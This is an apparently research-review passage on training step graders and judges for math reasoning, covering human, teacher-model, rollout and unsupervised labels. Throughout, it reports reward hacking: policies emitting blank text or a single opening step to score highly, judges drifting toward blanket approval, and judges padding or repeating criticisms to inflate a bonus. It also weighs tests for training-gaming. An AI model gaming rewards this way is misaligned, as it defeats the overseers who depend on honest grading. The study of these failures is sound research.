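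These numbers are made up, but they show that a critic needs to do more than find errors to help labelers. Labelers must also be able to tell real faults from invented ones, which is likely to be hardest on the steps where they most need help. Invented faults can also lead labelers to make the same mistake. If five people read the same persuasive critique of a sound step, all five may reject it, and a majority vote would then not correct the error.

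One of the four methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned by hand used reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. On chat replies, this recovered no more than 23% of the gap. But the teacher was a very small language model, and a person might make better use of the critiques.

### Testing a grader against its own labelers

Labelers' errors limit a grader most when most labelers make the same ones and a model can easily learn the pattern, such as approving any familiar-looking swap in the order of two sums. Random errors hardly limit a grader trained on enough data. When shared errors are hard to learn, the experiments with weak teachers suggest that a strong grader can avoid some of them.

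A test set labeled by the same people cannot show that a grader has avoided their shared errors, because its labels contain those errors. Suppose 4% of the test steps contain a gap that every labeler misses, and the other labels are correct. A grader that judges every step correctly will score 96%, while one that perfectly imitates the labelers will score 100%, so choosing by score would select the worse grader.

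Such a test can still show that a grader has learned to ignore random slips. On Alpaca, a set of chatbot replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, Wen, Ankner and colleagues' method beat training on human labels. One person labeled each training example, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. The model therefore became better than a single labeler at predicting what a group would prefer, but the result can't show that it corrected the group's mistakes.

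ProcessBench is a better test for graders trained on PRM800K because a different group, all experts, labeled it. A grader could get credit there for catching gaps that PRM800K's annotators missed, as long as the experts caught them. But the 7-billion-parameter grader that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K found less than a third of the errors in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH part, so a lack of skill or suitable training data probably limits it much more than the gaps its labelers missed.

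Checking final answers doesn't depend on labelers, but it misses false steps that don't change the answer. To test whether a grader shares its labelers' blind spots, researchers need steps whose correctness they know in some other way. They could insert subtle errors into proofs that specialists have verified, then check whether the grader catches the errors that ordinary labelers miss.

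## What does a grader inherit when another AI model supplies the labels?

A language model can mark steps far more cheaply than people can, and developers use one in three ways. The simplest is to give a model the problem and solution, ask it to find the first wrong step, and use its verdict directly. This requires no further training, but good judges are often large, and a training run may need millions of verdicts. Developers can instead have a large model, the *teacher*, mark a set of solutions once, then train a smaller grader, the *student*, on those marks. The third way is to do the same but keep only the marks that rollouts confirm.

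As with human labels, a student grader with unlimited data learns the probability that its teacher model would approve each step. Taking the majority of five verdicts from the teacher reduces the randomness in its labels, but the teacher's consistent mistakes remain because all five verdicts come from the same model.

### Keeping the labels that rollouts confirm

Zhang and colleagues' Qwen experiments cover all three arrangements. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model. The table compares the teacher's ProcessBench results with those of two 7-billion-parameter graders trained on its labels.

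| | Errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions approved, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, prompted as a judge | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 |
| Student, all 860,000 samples | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Final grader, confirmed labels only | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |

The first student was more lenient than its teacher and found fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues then applied their *consensus filter*, which kept the samples on which the teacher's labels matched the rollout labels, about 40% of the total. A grader trained on this smaller set did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all the teacher's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

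The final grader came from a larger training run, in which the filter kept 1.5 million of 3 million samples, and it scored 12 points higher than its teacher. The improvement may come from the extra data, from a starting model specialized in mathematics, or from the rollouts, which depend on known final answers and so add information that the teacher's marks may lack. The experiments don't separate these causes.

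If the teacher marks the false line in a solution like Tyrion's but some continuation from it succeeds, the filter discards the solution. If the teacher misses the line too, the solution stays in the training data as an example of correct reasoning. It will almost never stay with its error marked, because every continuation from the false line would have to fail. The final grader still found about half of such errors in ProcessBench, so that ability must come from its training on other errors or from its starting model.

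How much an agreement is worth depends on whether the two checks fail on the same steps. If each misses a share $e$ of the errors, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e).$$

For $e = 0.2$, both checks miss 4% of errors if their misses are independent, 12% if $\rho = 0.5$ and 20% if they coincide. In Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, Qwen models wrote the solutions, completed them and judged them, and the grader started from a Qwen model. Models from one family may well miss the same errors, so agreement among them is probably weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. The rollouts miss nearly all errors that leave the answer intact, so the share of these errors that both checks miss is close to the teacher's miss rate.

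### Judges whose own training rewarded results

Some prompted judges do better than most trained graders. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists average F1 scores on ProcessBench of 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7. o1-mini comes first although it is by far the oldest. Its scores on all four parts of the benchmark match, to the decimal, those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, so they probably come from an earlier test. The order may therefore reflect the prompts, or how long each model reasoned, more than ability.

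OpenAI trained o1-mini by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such training usually rewards results that a program can check, though OpenAI has not published its full training method. A judge trained this way might solve the problem itself and trust any solution that reaches the same answer. If it found every error in solutions with wrong answers but missed every error in solutions with right ones, it would find 500 of the 759 errors on Omni-MATH, or 65.9%, and approve every correct solution, for an F1 of 79.4. GPT-5.4-Instruct got 69.1 on this part and Claude Opus 4.7 got 73.4, so we can't tell from their scores alone that they look past the final answer.

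In Zhang and colleagues' figures, o1-mini located 74.8% of the Omni-MATH errors, or about 568. At most 500 of these were in solutions with wrong answers, so it must have found at least 68 in solutions with right answers. A model can therefore learn to judge steps even if its training mostly rewarded correct final answers. A plausible reason is that noticing its own mistakes helps a model solve long problems. Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, builds on a similar idea.

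But training in long reasoning doesn't reliably make a model a better judge. Fan and colleagues also prompted two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the one trained to think at length scored 60.3, while the other scored 63.8. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview found 61.4% of the errors in OlympiadBench, while the 72-billion-parameter teacher found 38.7%. QwQ, however, approved only 54.6% of the correct solutions, compared with the teacher's 92.6%.

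A judge that is very accurate on a benchmark can still give a policy bad incentives, because the benchmark's solutions weren't written to please that judge. For example, a judge might catch 99% of calculation slips but only 10% of misused theorems. If slips make up 99% of a policy's errors and misused theorems the rest, the judge catches 98% of all errors. Training on its scores then makes slips rarer and misused theorems more common, because the judge usually misses those. Once misused theorems make up 99% of the errors, the same judge catches only 11%. The incentive depends on which errors the judge misses, which is hard to tell from its average accuracy on a fixed set of solutions.

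### A signal without labels

The method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does without step labels, checked answers and a separate teacher. It starts from the probabilities that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to a plus or a minus sign after each step. To score the guess that step $j$ is the first wrong one, a program puts a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step $j$, then adds up the log probabilities of these signs:

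$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+ .$$

The guess that no step is wrong puts a plus after every step. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after the three steps of a solution. The guess that step 2 is the first error then has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error.

So far this is a prompted judge that reports probabilities. The program differs by putting about 13 solutions into one text and scoring the guesses for all of them together, so the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Guesses score well if the model can predict each one from the others, much as in the search for consistent labels by Wen, Ankner and colleagues. Reinforcement learning then trains a grader, built as a small add-on to the same Qwen model, to make guesses with high joint scores.

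This gives the grader its own reward, which has loopholes. In early experiments, giving every solution the same verdict, such as "no step is wrong", also produced a high joint score. The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than roughly three quarters of the guesses are at one of the two extremes, "the first step is wrong" or "no step is wrong". They also rewarded the grader for keeping its guesses spread out. When they made this second reward too small, the guesses soon became nearly certain and the joint score reached its highest level. The researchers took this as a sign that the grader might be fitting quirks of the score.

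The finished grader averaged an F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with about 37 for the Qwen model that supplied its training signal, when that model judged each solution separately. The best supervised graders still score far higher. But when choosing the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised grader picked a right answer 60.1% of the time, about the same as the 60.0% for a grader that the researchers trained from the same starting model on PRM800K's human labels.

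"Unsupervised" describes the labels, and some outcome information may still reach the grader. The training solutions came from PRM800K, where researchers had mostly selected solutions with wrong final answers. The paper states that the later training of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used no step labels, which leaves open whether it used final answers.

### What the labels pass on to the policy

The two graders were almost equally good at choosing solutions, but they had very different effects on the policies trained on their scores. The training method rewarded each solution roughly by its lowest step score. With the grader trained on human labels, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy collapsed within 50 updates and produced blank lines or very short, meaningless text, which the grader scored at about 0.65. With the unsupervised grader, the same policy and a smaller one finished training with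 no sign of reward hacking. The smaller policy's accuracy was about 4 points higher than when its reward came from checking final answers.

A third policy, the general model Qwen2.5-7B, hacked both graders. With the human-label grader, it began to produce blank output after about 30 updates. With the unsupervised grader, it learned after about 100 updates to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$, it stated only the two cases to consider and scored 0.99. Neither trick helps the policy reach a right answer. Writing almost nothing is a good strategy if a grader rewards only the absence of mistakes, so removing outcomes from the reward creates a different problem.

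The graders differed both in their labels and in how they learned from them. To separate the two effects, the researchers had the unsupervised grader label PRM800K's solutions, then trained a new grader on those labels with ordinary supervised training. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the new grader's scores, it wrote its whole solution as one long step instead of returning to the earlier blank output. The researchers conclude that the type of reward hacking depends mainly on the pattern in the labels, not on the grader's training method.

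This is the most direct evidence here that a student inherits traits from its teacher. The student picked up its teacher's resistance to blank output, which no one had trained it to have. The match was imperfect, since the policy exploited the teacher with an unfinished solution and the student with a complete one. The test also used only one policy and doesn't show what in the human labels made blank output score so well.

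### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student may even pick up traits that its training data never mention. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this effect, a 2025 finding called *subliminal learning*. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. A program keeps only the numbers, and a student trained on them may then name the cat as its favorite animal more often than before. In these experiments the teacher and the student start from the same base model, so the results give no reason to expect transfer between unrelated models.

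Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even with a shared base model. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. It was strongest for corrections of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the text. One student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The original finding also covered OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, whose training method is not public, so the LoRA explanation is untested there.

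Most student graders are unlikely to show this effect. Zhang and colleagues' teacher had ten times as many parameters as their student, so the two can't have shared starting weights. The unsupervised grader is more likely to show it, because it is a medium-sized LoRA correction to the same model that supplies its signal, and it has the same system prompt in training and in use. But it learns only from scores for plus and minus signs, which can carry much less information about a hidden trait than thousands of number sequences. A student that also learns to imitate its teacher's written explanations would be more likely to pick up such a trait.

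A judge may favor its own outputs. A model assigns a high probability to its own phrasing, and if that probability raises its grades, it will be too lenient with policies from its own family. Researchers could test for this by having judges from two families grade solutions by policies from both, then checking whether each judge is more lenient towards its own family than the other judge is.

### An audit of a teacher's labels

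Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) ran something close to half of that test in *PRO-Step*. They trained a policy to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps, and they wanted a grader that rejects bad steps even when the final answer is right. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, labeled 109,664 steps as good or bad and wrote a reason for each. The model's instructions included the correct final answer, so these labels can carry outcome information too.

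Claude Opus 4.7 then re-marked 500 of the steps under the same rules. QwQ had approved 274 of them, and Claude approved 255. QwQ may slightly favor a related model's work, since the policy in the main experiments is also a Qwen model. The difference is equally consistent with QwQ being a little lenient toward all models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require steps written by a model from another family.

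The two judges agreed on 80.6% of the steps. Cohen's κ corrects this figure for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge handed out its verdicts at random, at its usual rates. Here $p_e$ is about 50%, which gives a κ of 0.61. The result varied widely by type of step.

| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | κ |
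|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

On reasoning steps the judges agreed 28 times out of 50, when chance alone would have produced about 25 agreements. With so few steps, the true κ could plausibly be between slightly below 0 and about 0.4. Kim and colleagues say agreement was low because deciding whether a thought adds useful information is subjective. They also point out that reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit and 0.5% of the full training data. Unreliable labels on these steps may therefore have little effect on their own grader. But in written mathematics almost every step is reasoning, so the overall κ of 0.61 doesn't show how well a teacher would label mathematical solutions. Judges may agree more easily on mathematical steps, since they usually have to decide whether a step is true rather than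 whether it is useful.

Two AI models can make the same mistake, so Kim and colleagues marked the steps of 50 solutions themselves and agreed with QwQ on 84%. They report no κ for this check. If they approved steps as often as QwQ did across the whole dataset (64%), chance agreement would be about 54% and κ about 0.65, close to the κ for Claude.

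## Does reinforcement learning teach a grader to check steps or only to score well?

Most of the trained graders discussed so far output a score, which supervised training moved towards a label. A generative judge writes an analysis before its verdict, but step labels don't show what a good analysis looks like. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a reward for the finished judgment.

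The usual algorithm is GRPO, which works on a judge's written judgments just as it works on a policy's solutions. A program gives the judge one solution or step and samples $G$ written judgments of it. Judgment $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Its *advantage* is the difference from the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

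If three of four judgments match the label, each of the three gets an advantage of +0.25 and the fourth gets −0.75. (Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) Training then makes every token of the three matching judgments more likely and every token of the fourth less likely. If all four match, or none do, every advantage is zero and that example provides no training signal.

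The reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label, but it reinforces the whole analysis, so a lucky guess is reinforced as much as a careful check. Over many examples, training should still favor careful checking, because careful checking earns the reward more often. But guessing a yes-or-no verdict succeeds half the time. If a judge can assess 60% of steps and flips a coin for the rest, 80% of its verdicts are right, and a quarter of those are right by luck.

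*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) teaches a judge to write its analysis by imitation and applies reinforcement learning only to the token that states the verdict. But the judge imitates only analyses that ended in the right verdict, so training still selects analyses by their outcome.

### Reinforcement learning on rollout labels

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a project from Meta, trained judges this way on individual steps. The researchers first changed what counts as a step. Programs usually split a solution at blank lines, which can separate the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from the equation they introduce. A larger model divided solutions that reached the right answer into chunks that each had one purpose, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy to mark such chunks itself. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, this reduced the average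 number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 without changing its accuracy.

They then chose 40,000 problems that the policy solved in some of 16 attempts but not in all of them, and had the policy complete each solution 16 times from every chunk. Even with fewer steps, this took about 14 days on eight GPUs for the larger policy. They tried three rules for turning the success rates into labels:

- the ordinary hard label, which is positive if any completion succeeds
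- a ratio rule, which is positive if the success rate after the chunk is more than a set fraction (0.7 for the larger policy) of the rate before it
- a combined rule based on the work of Setlur and colleagues, which adds the success rate to a multiple of the change in a prover's success rate.

A mistake that lowers the success rate from 0.75 to 0.25 passes under the hard label but fails under the ratio rule, because its ratio is 0.33. A harmless false step, such as the claim that there are 2 days in a day, passes under all three rules.

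The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It is told to check the new chunk for explicit errors, but its reward depends on whether its verdict matches the rollout label. When a step is false but harmless, a judge that follows its instructions and reports the error gets no reward.

Xiong and colleagues compared these judges with graders trained on the same kinds of labels with supervised learning. The table gives average ProcessBench scores for models with 7 billion parameters. The last column gives scores without a step called balancing.

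| Rule for labels | Supervised grader | Judge, reinforcement learning | Same judge, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 38.9 | 53.8 | 40.0 |
| Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 | 47.9 |
| Combined | 39.7 | 61.9 | 49.4 |

A more detailed table in the paper gives supervised scores that differ by up to 3 points, which is small compared with the gaps here. The paper defines its score as the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with right final answers and accuracy on solutions with wrong ones. ProcessBench instead groups solutions by whether they contain an error, so the scores can be compared fairly within the table but only roughly with F1 scores from other papers.

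Both the written analysis and the reinforcement learning contributed to the improvement. With the ratio rule, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.5 when it wrote an analysis and 47.9 when it gave only a verdict. The analysis made much less difference in a 1.5-billion-parameter model (36.2 against 34.3), presumably because a weaker model's reasoning is less useful. When the smaller model was fine-tuned on a fixed set of judgments with correct verdicts, it scored 23.1, slightly below the supervised grader's 24.1.

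A judge can therefore benefit much more from rollout labels than a supervised grader does. The labels contain no more information about whether steps are true, so the improvement probably comes from mathematical knowledge that the base model already had and could apply by writing out an analysis. But all of these comparisons are with other trained graders, so they don't show how much of that ability the model had as a judge before training.

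In a practical test, the judge checked each chunk as the policy wrote it, and the policy rewrote rejected chunks up to five times. This raised the larger policy's average accuracy on two sets of problems from 57.4% to 63.3%, while using the best supervised grader raised it to 61.5%.

### How judges learned to say "correct"

Under the hard-label rule, 70.2% of the chunks written by the small policy had positive labels, so a judge that always answers "Positive" would earn an average reward of 0.702 on them. In early experiments, Xiong and colleagues found that unbalanced data could make judges degenerate toward this behavior. They therefore discarded positive examples until the two labels were equally common, which lowers the average reward for always answering "Positive" to 0.5.

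Training without balanced data lowered the larger judges' scores by 12 to 14 points. On the OlympiadBench part, the judge trained with the ratio rule found 57.2% of the errors in wrong-answer solutions with balanced data and 29.8% without it. Without balancing, its accuracy on right-answer solutions rose from 48.2% to 65.8%, as one would expect from a judge that approves more often. Supervised training can also teach a grader to favor the more common label, but Xiong and colleagues found that online training strengthened this bias until training became unstable and the model collapsed.

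A narrower range of verdicts also slowed learning. The larger judge soon gave the same verdict in all four samples, so every advantage was zero, and its performance stalled after about 200 updates. The researchers reduced this problem by letting each update raise a token's probability further than GRPO normally allows, which kept unlikely judgments from disappearing as quickly.

Balancing stops blanket approval from paying, but the labels still reward a judge for approving harmless false steps.

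### A reward for the final verdict alone

An earlier system, RL-Tango, had a judge assess every step but rewarded only its verdict on the final answer. RL-Tango scored 43.9 on ProcessBench. Xiong and colleagues scored higher and took this as strong evidence that step labels provide a better signal. TIPS, published about a year later by Fan and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that conclusion.

In TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), the judge sees a problem and a solution divided into numbered paragraphs. It is instructed to find where the reasoning first becomes invalid, then label each paragraph 1 or 0 and the final answer correct or incorrect. A paragraph gets 0 if it is wrong, unsupported, or dependent on an earlier error. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict on the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the paragraph labels. GRPO then reinforces the whole response,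 including the unchecked paragraph labels.

The idea is that checking steps helps a judge decide whether the answer is right. In one example, a solution evaluates $0^{(5^{6431564})}$ by stating that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and concludes that the answer is 1. An untrained 4-billion-parameter judge identified the expression as 0 raised to a large power, not a positive number raised to the power 0, and rejected both that paragraph and the conclusion. Judgments like this earn the reward because they find the mistake, so training should make them more common.

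Fan and colleagues used this method on both of the small Qwen models they had also prompted as judges, the "instruct" version of Qwen3-4B and the "thinking" version, which reasons at length. They trained both on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. They also retrained two earlier kinds of outcome-trained grader, starting from the instruct version.

| Grader with 4 billion parameters | Solutions with outcome labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
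|---|---|---|
| Instruct, prompted only | 0 | 63.8 |
| Thinking, prompted only | 0 | 60.3 |
| *AutoPSV*'s method | 3,200 | 28.6 |
| *AutoPSV*'s method | 197,000 | 45.3 |
| Implicit step grader | 3,200 | 26.7 |
| Implicit step grader | 197,000 | 41.5 |
| TIPS, instruct | 3,200 | 77.7 |
| TIPS, thinking | 3,200 | 85.2 |

The best TIPS judge scored about twice as high as the earlier outcome-only methods, using a sixtieth of the data. But those earlier methods scored well below the prompted instruct model they started from. A fairer measure of what a model learns from TIPS is its gain over its own score before training, which is 13.9 points for the instruct version and 24.9 for the thinking version.

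These gains took only about 100 updates, so training probably brought out an ability the models already had. The thinking version could solve 80% of the problems in a recent competition for strong high-school students, so it must have been able to check most of the arithmetic in grade-school problems. Yet its F1 on those problems was 52.1 before training and 89.5 after.

Better problem-solving doesn't explain the improvement that came from rewarding the models for judging answers. After that training, the thinking version's accuracy on two competitions rose by less than 2 points, while the instruct version's stayed the same on one and fell on the other. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train the instruct version to solve problems, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

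The gains from training depended on the written analysis. When the instruct version gave only labels, its starting score was 47.5, and training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9, while its accuracy on final answers fell by 5.6 points. These judgments averaged 48 tokens instead of about 1,800, and the model gave nearly all the probability to one choice for each token, so different samples were almost identical. GRPO can't learn from a group of identical judgments. The experiment therefore shows that writing an analysis makes the training work, but not how much of the benefit comes from better reasoning and how much from having different judgments to compare.

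The improvement was also much smaller when the judge chose the best of eight solutions. The thinking version picked a right answer 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% afterward. Locating errors and choosing solutions are different tasks, and the prompted model was already good at choosing solutions.

### Errors that leave the answer right

TIPS has an advantage over rollout labels on a solution like Tyrion's. The judge gets the full reward if it labels the second line wrong and the final answer correct. But it must work out that the final answer is correct despite the mistake.

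Suppose GRPO samples eight judgments of Tyrion's solution. Four miss the false line and call the answer right. Three find it and conclude that the answer must be wrong. One finds it, solves the problem independently and calls the answer right. Five of the eight get the reward, so those five each have an advantage of +0.375 and the other three each have −0.625. The advantages of the four judgments that found the error add up to $0.375 - 3 \times 0.625 = -1.5$, and those of the four that missed it add up to +1.5. Training on this example would teach the judge to overlook the error, unless finding an error and then checking the answer independently became more common.

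A judge can earn a high average F1 on ProcessBench without catching any errors in solutions that reach the right answer. One that approved every correct solution and caught the errors behind wrong answers but no others would average 88.8, higher than the best TIPS judge's 85.2. On Omni-MATH, the TIPS judge scored 80.0 and this hypothetical judge would score 79.4, so the TIPS judge must have found at least a few errors behind right answers, but it could have reached that score without finding more. Fan and colleagues report no separate result for solutions with right answers and flawed steps. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can teach a judge to locate errors, but it leaves open whether the judge also learns to excuse errors that don't make the answer wrong.

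### What the information bound proves

Fan and colleagues support their method with an inequality:

$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)\;-\;H_b(P_e)\;-\;H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R).$$

$D$ is whether the final answer is right, and $\mathbf{Y}$ is the list of true step labels. $R$ is the judge's internal representation after reading the solution and before writing anything. $Z$ is the written analysis. $H$ is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The left side, $I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R)$, is how many bits of information about the step labels the analysis adds to what $R$ already contains.

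The first term on the right, $H(D\mid R)$, is the uncertainty about the answer that remains before the judge writes its analysis. The second depends on $P_e$, the share of wrong final-answer verdicts, through $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The last, $H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R)$, is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when every true step label is known. Harmless false steps make this term larger.

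The verdict depends only on $R$ and $Z$, so if verdicts are accurate and $R$ alone leaves the answer uncertain, $Z$ must supply at least $H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)$ of information about the answer. Some of that information may be unrelated to the steps, but the unrelated part can't exceed the uncertainty that remains once the step labels are known. Subtracting that remaining uncertainty gives the bound.

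Suppose half the solutions have right answers and $R$ gives no hint which, so the first term is 1. Suppose also that 10% of verdicts are wrong, so the second term is 0.47. In the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, knowing whether a solution contains an error leaves about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about its final answer. The analysis must then carry at least

$$1 - 0.47 - 0.11 = 0.42 \text{ bits}$$

about the steps. In the Omni-MATH part, where harmless errors are common, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.70 bits. The bound becomes −0.17, which guarantees nothing because information is never negative. (Knowing where the error is could reduce the remaining uncertainty and raise both results somewhat.)

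The bound has a more serious limit, which Fan and colleagues do not discuss. $D$ has only two possible values, so $H(D\mid R)$ is at most one bit, and the other terms only subtract from it. Locating an error takes more information. If half of all ten-step solutions are correct and the first error in the others is equally likely to be at any step, identifying the first error, or its absence, takes $1+\tfrac12\log_2 10 \approx 2.66$ bits. An analysis that consists only of "there is a mistake somewhere" can supply one bit and satisfy the bound at its highest possible value without identifying a step.

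The first term also depends on a generous reading of $R$. The text of a problem and solution determines whether the answer is right, although working it out may be hard. If the internal representation preserves the whole text, then $H(D\mid R)$ is zero and the bound is vacuous, because entropy measures missing information, not the computation needed to use the information available. It is reasonable to think that a judge must reason before it can decide, but the inequality doesn't express this well.

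The evidence that TIPS judges locate errors is therefore experimental. It includes the ProcessBench scores and a review in which two annotators with doctoral-level training read the instruct version's feedback on 60 solutions. The feedback correctly located the first error in 47 solutions and accurately explained the error in 38 of those.

### When outcome accuracy and step accuracy separate

In most of the runs that Fan and colleagues tracked, accuracy on final answers and accuracy on steps rose together. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older general model, whose accuracy on final answers rose quickly while its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. A version of the model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, improved on both measures and then held steady.

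Fan and colleagues suggest that the first model learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without properly working out which step was at fault. This would be expected if checking steps is only one way to earn the reward. A model that already checks steps well will earn more by doing it better, while a weaker model may gain more from other clues.

The researchers suggest stopping training when accuracy on final answers levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter. This rule needs no step labels, and they report that it reduced the decline. But the rule relies on a pattern seen in a few models, and a judge could presumably learn a shortcut while still writing long responses.

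TIPS also helped less on *agent tasks*, in which a model searches for information or uses other tools over several turns. After training on 2,905 records of these tasks, three judges improved at finding the first bad step by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B, for example, went from 43.7% to 49.1%. One of the other judges got worse at checking multi-step question answering, falling from 56.8% to 53.6%.

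Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent may fail because it never looked for necessary evidence, even though every step it took was reasonable. It may also succeed after a careless step. This makes $H(D\mid\mathbf{Y},R)$ larger in the bound, so an accurate verdict on the outcome requires less knowledge of the steps. Many of the tasks for which developers might want process supervision for safety reasons have this loose connection.

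### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Judges of whole responses provide more evidence about how rewarding only the verdict affects a judge's analysis. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies judges that compare two responses and say which is better. In one example, both responses explain the causes of the French Revolution, but the second contains historical mistakes. The judge correctly preferred the first, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the first was better organized. A reward for the verdict alone would reinforce the false claim that both were factually correct.

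To measure how often judges reach the right verdict with flawed criticism, researchers compared the judges' criticisms with ones people had written for the same responses. An AI model decided whether the main points matched. When the verdict was right, the criticism was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning.

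These figures may be somewhat too high, since a judge can have a good reason that the human critic didn't mention. The researchers checked their method on only 49 examples, and it judged the criticism correctly in 92% of them when Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparison. The two general models also had high rates, so verdict-only training of judges isn't the only cause.

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from having only two possible verdicts. They say right answers with invalid reasoning are very rare in mathematics because a right answer is hard to guess. Their test on MATH problems supports this, but an AI model checked the reasoning, and the ProcessBench experts found such cases fairly common. A step grader also has only two possible verdicts on each step, so by the same argument it could guess the right one even when the subject is mathematics.

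As a remedy, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for criticisms that match the human ones. A judge got 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus up to 1 more if the verdict was right and the criticism matched. On examples without human criticisms, a second model estimated the bonus. Compared with a verdict-only reward, the bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.9 points. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model, also uses a second grader to check the first one's reasons.

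The bonus changed the judge's analyses more than its accuracy. The judge trained on verdicts alone used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its criticisms, while the one trained with the bonus used 4,436. The verdict-only judge relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other more often named specific faults. Verdict-only training apparently lets a judge settle on stock phrases, because the reward doesn't depend on whether they fit the response.

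### How the added reward was hacked

The bonus for good reasons created new ways to cheat. Wang and colleagues first measured *recall*, the share of the human critic's points that the judge also made. If the human critic made two points, a judge that listed both along with eighteen irrelevant ones would still have perfect recall. The judge learned to list an excessive number of criticisms, which raised its reward during training and lowered its benchmark scores.

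They therefore switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the judge's points that match. In this example that share is only 10%, and the F1 is 0.18. Late in longer training runs, the judge began repeating the same criticism many times. Its responses became extremely long, and its bonus rose while its verdicts got worse. The bonus probably rose because the comparison counted each copy of a matching point as another match. The researchers then told the comparing model to check for repetition first.

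Both tricks exploited the reward for the quality of criticisms. A judge rewarded only for its verdict would have gained nothing from either one. Rewarding the judge's reasons as well improved them on average, but it required another AI model to score them, and the judge learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

### Is any of this training-gaming?

The piled-up and repeated criticisms are clear cases of reward hacking, since the judges got higher scores without writing better criticisms. The drift towards "Positive" in the STEPWISER experiments is a simpler case, because the judge could earn reward by approving nearly everything without checking anything. The decline of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is probably reward hacking too, if Fan and colleagues are right about the shortcut. When a prompted model reaches a right verdict for a wrong reason, it has only made a mistake, but the mistake can become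 reward hacking if training reinforces it.

None of these cases shows training-gaming, which would require a judge to understand its training. Trial and error is enough to explain all of them. The experiments don't rule out training-gaming either, since the researchers reported no tests for it and were measuring accuracy.

Judges trained on rollout labels would be a good place to look. When a step is false but harmless, the rewarded verdict is "Positive", and a judge can give it either by missing the error or by noticing it and passing the step anyway. Researchers could search for analyses that identify a real error and still end in "Positive". Even those might come from trial and error, so an analysis that refers to how the verdict will be scored would be stronger evidence. Researchers could also tell the judge that nobody will score its verdicts and see whether it starts rejecting harmless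 errors it used to pass.

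## Does supervised training keep a grader from gaming its training?

Supervised training on fixed labels removes most of the ways judges have hacked their rewards, such as repeating a criticism to collect its bonus twice. But it doesn't determine why a grader gives the labeled verdict, so a model that already tends to aim for a high score can keep that tendency through training. In the experiments below, researchers measured this tendency in policies but not in step graders.

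### How the two updates differ

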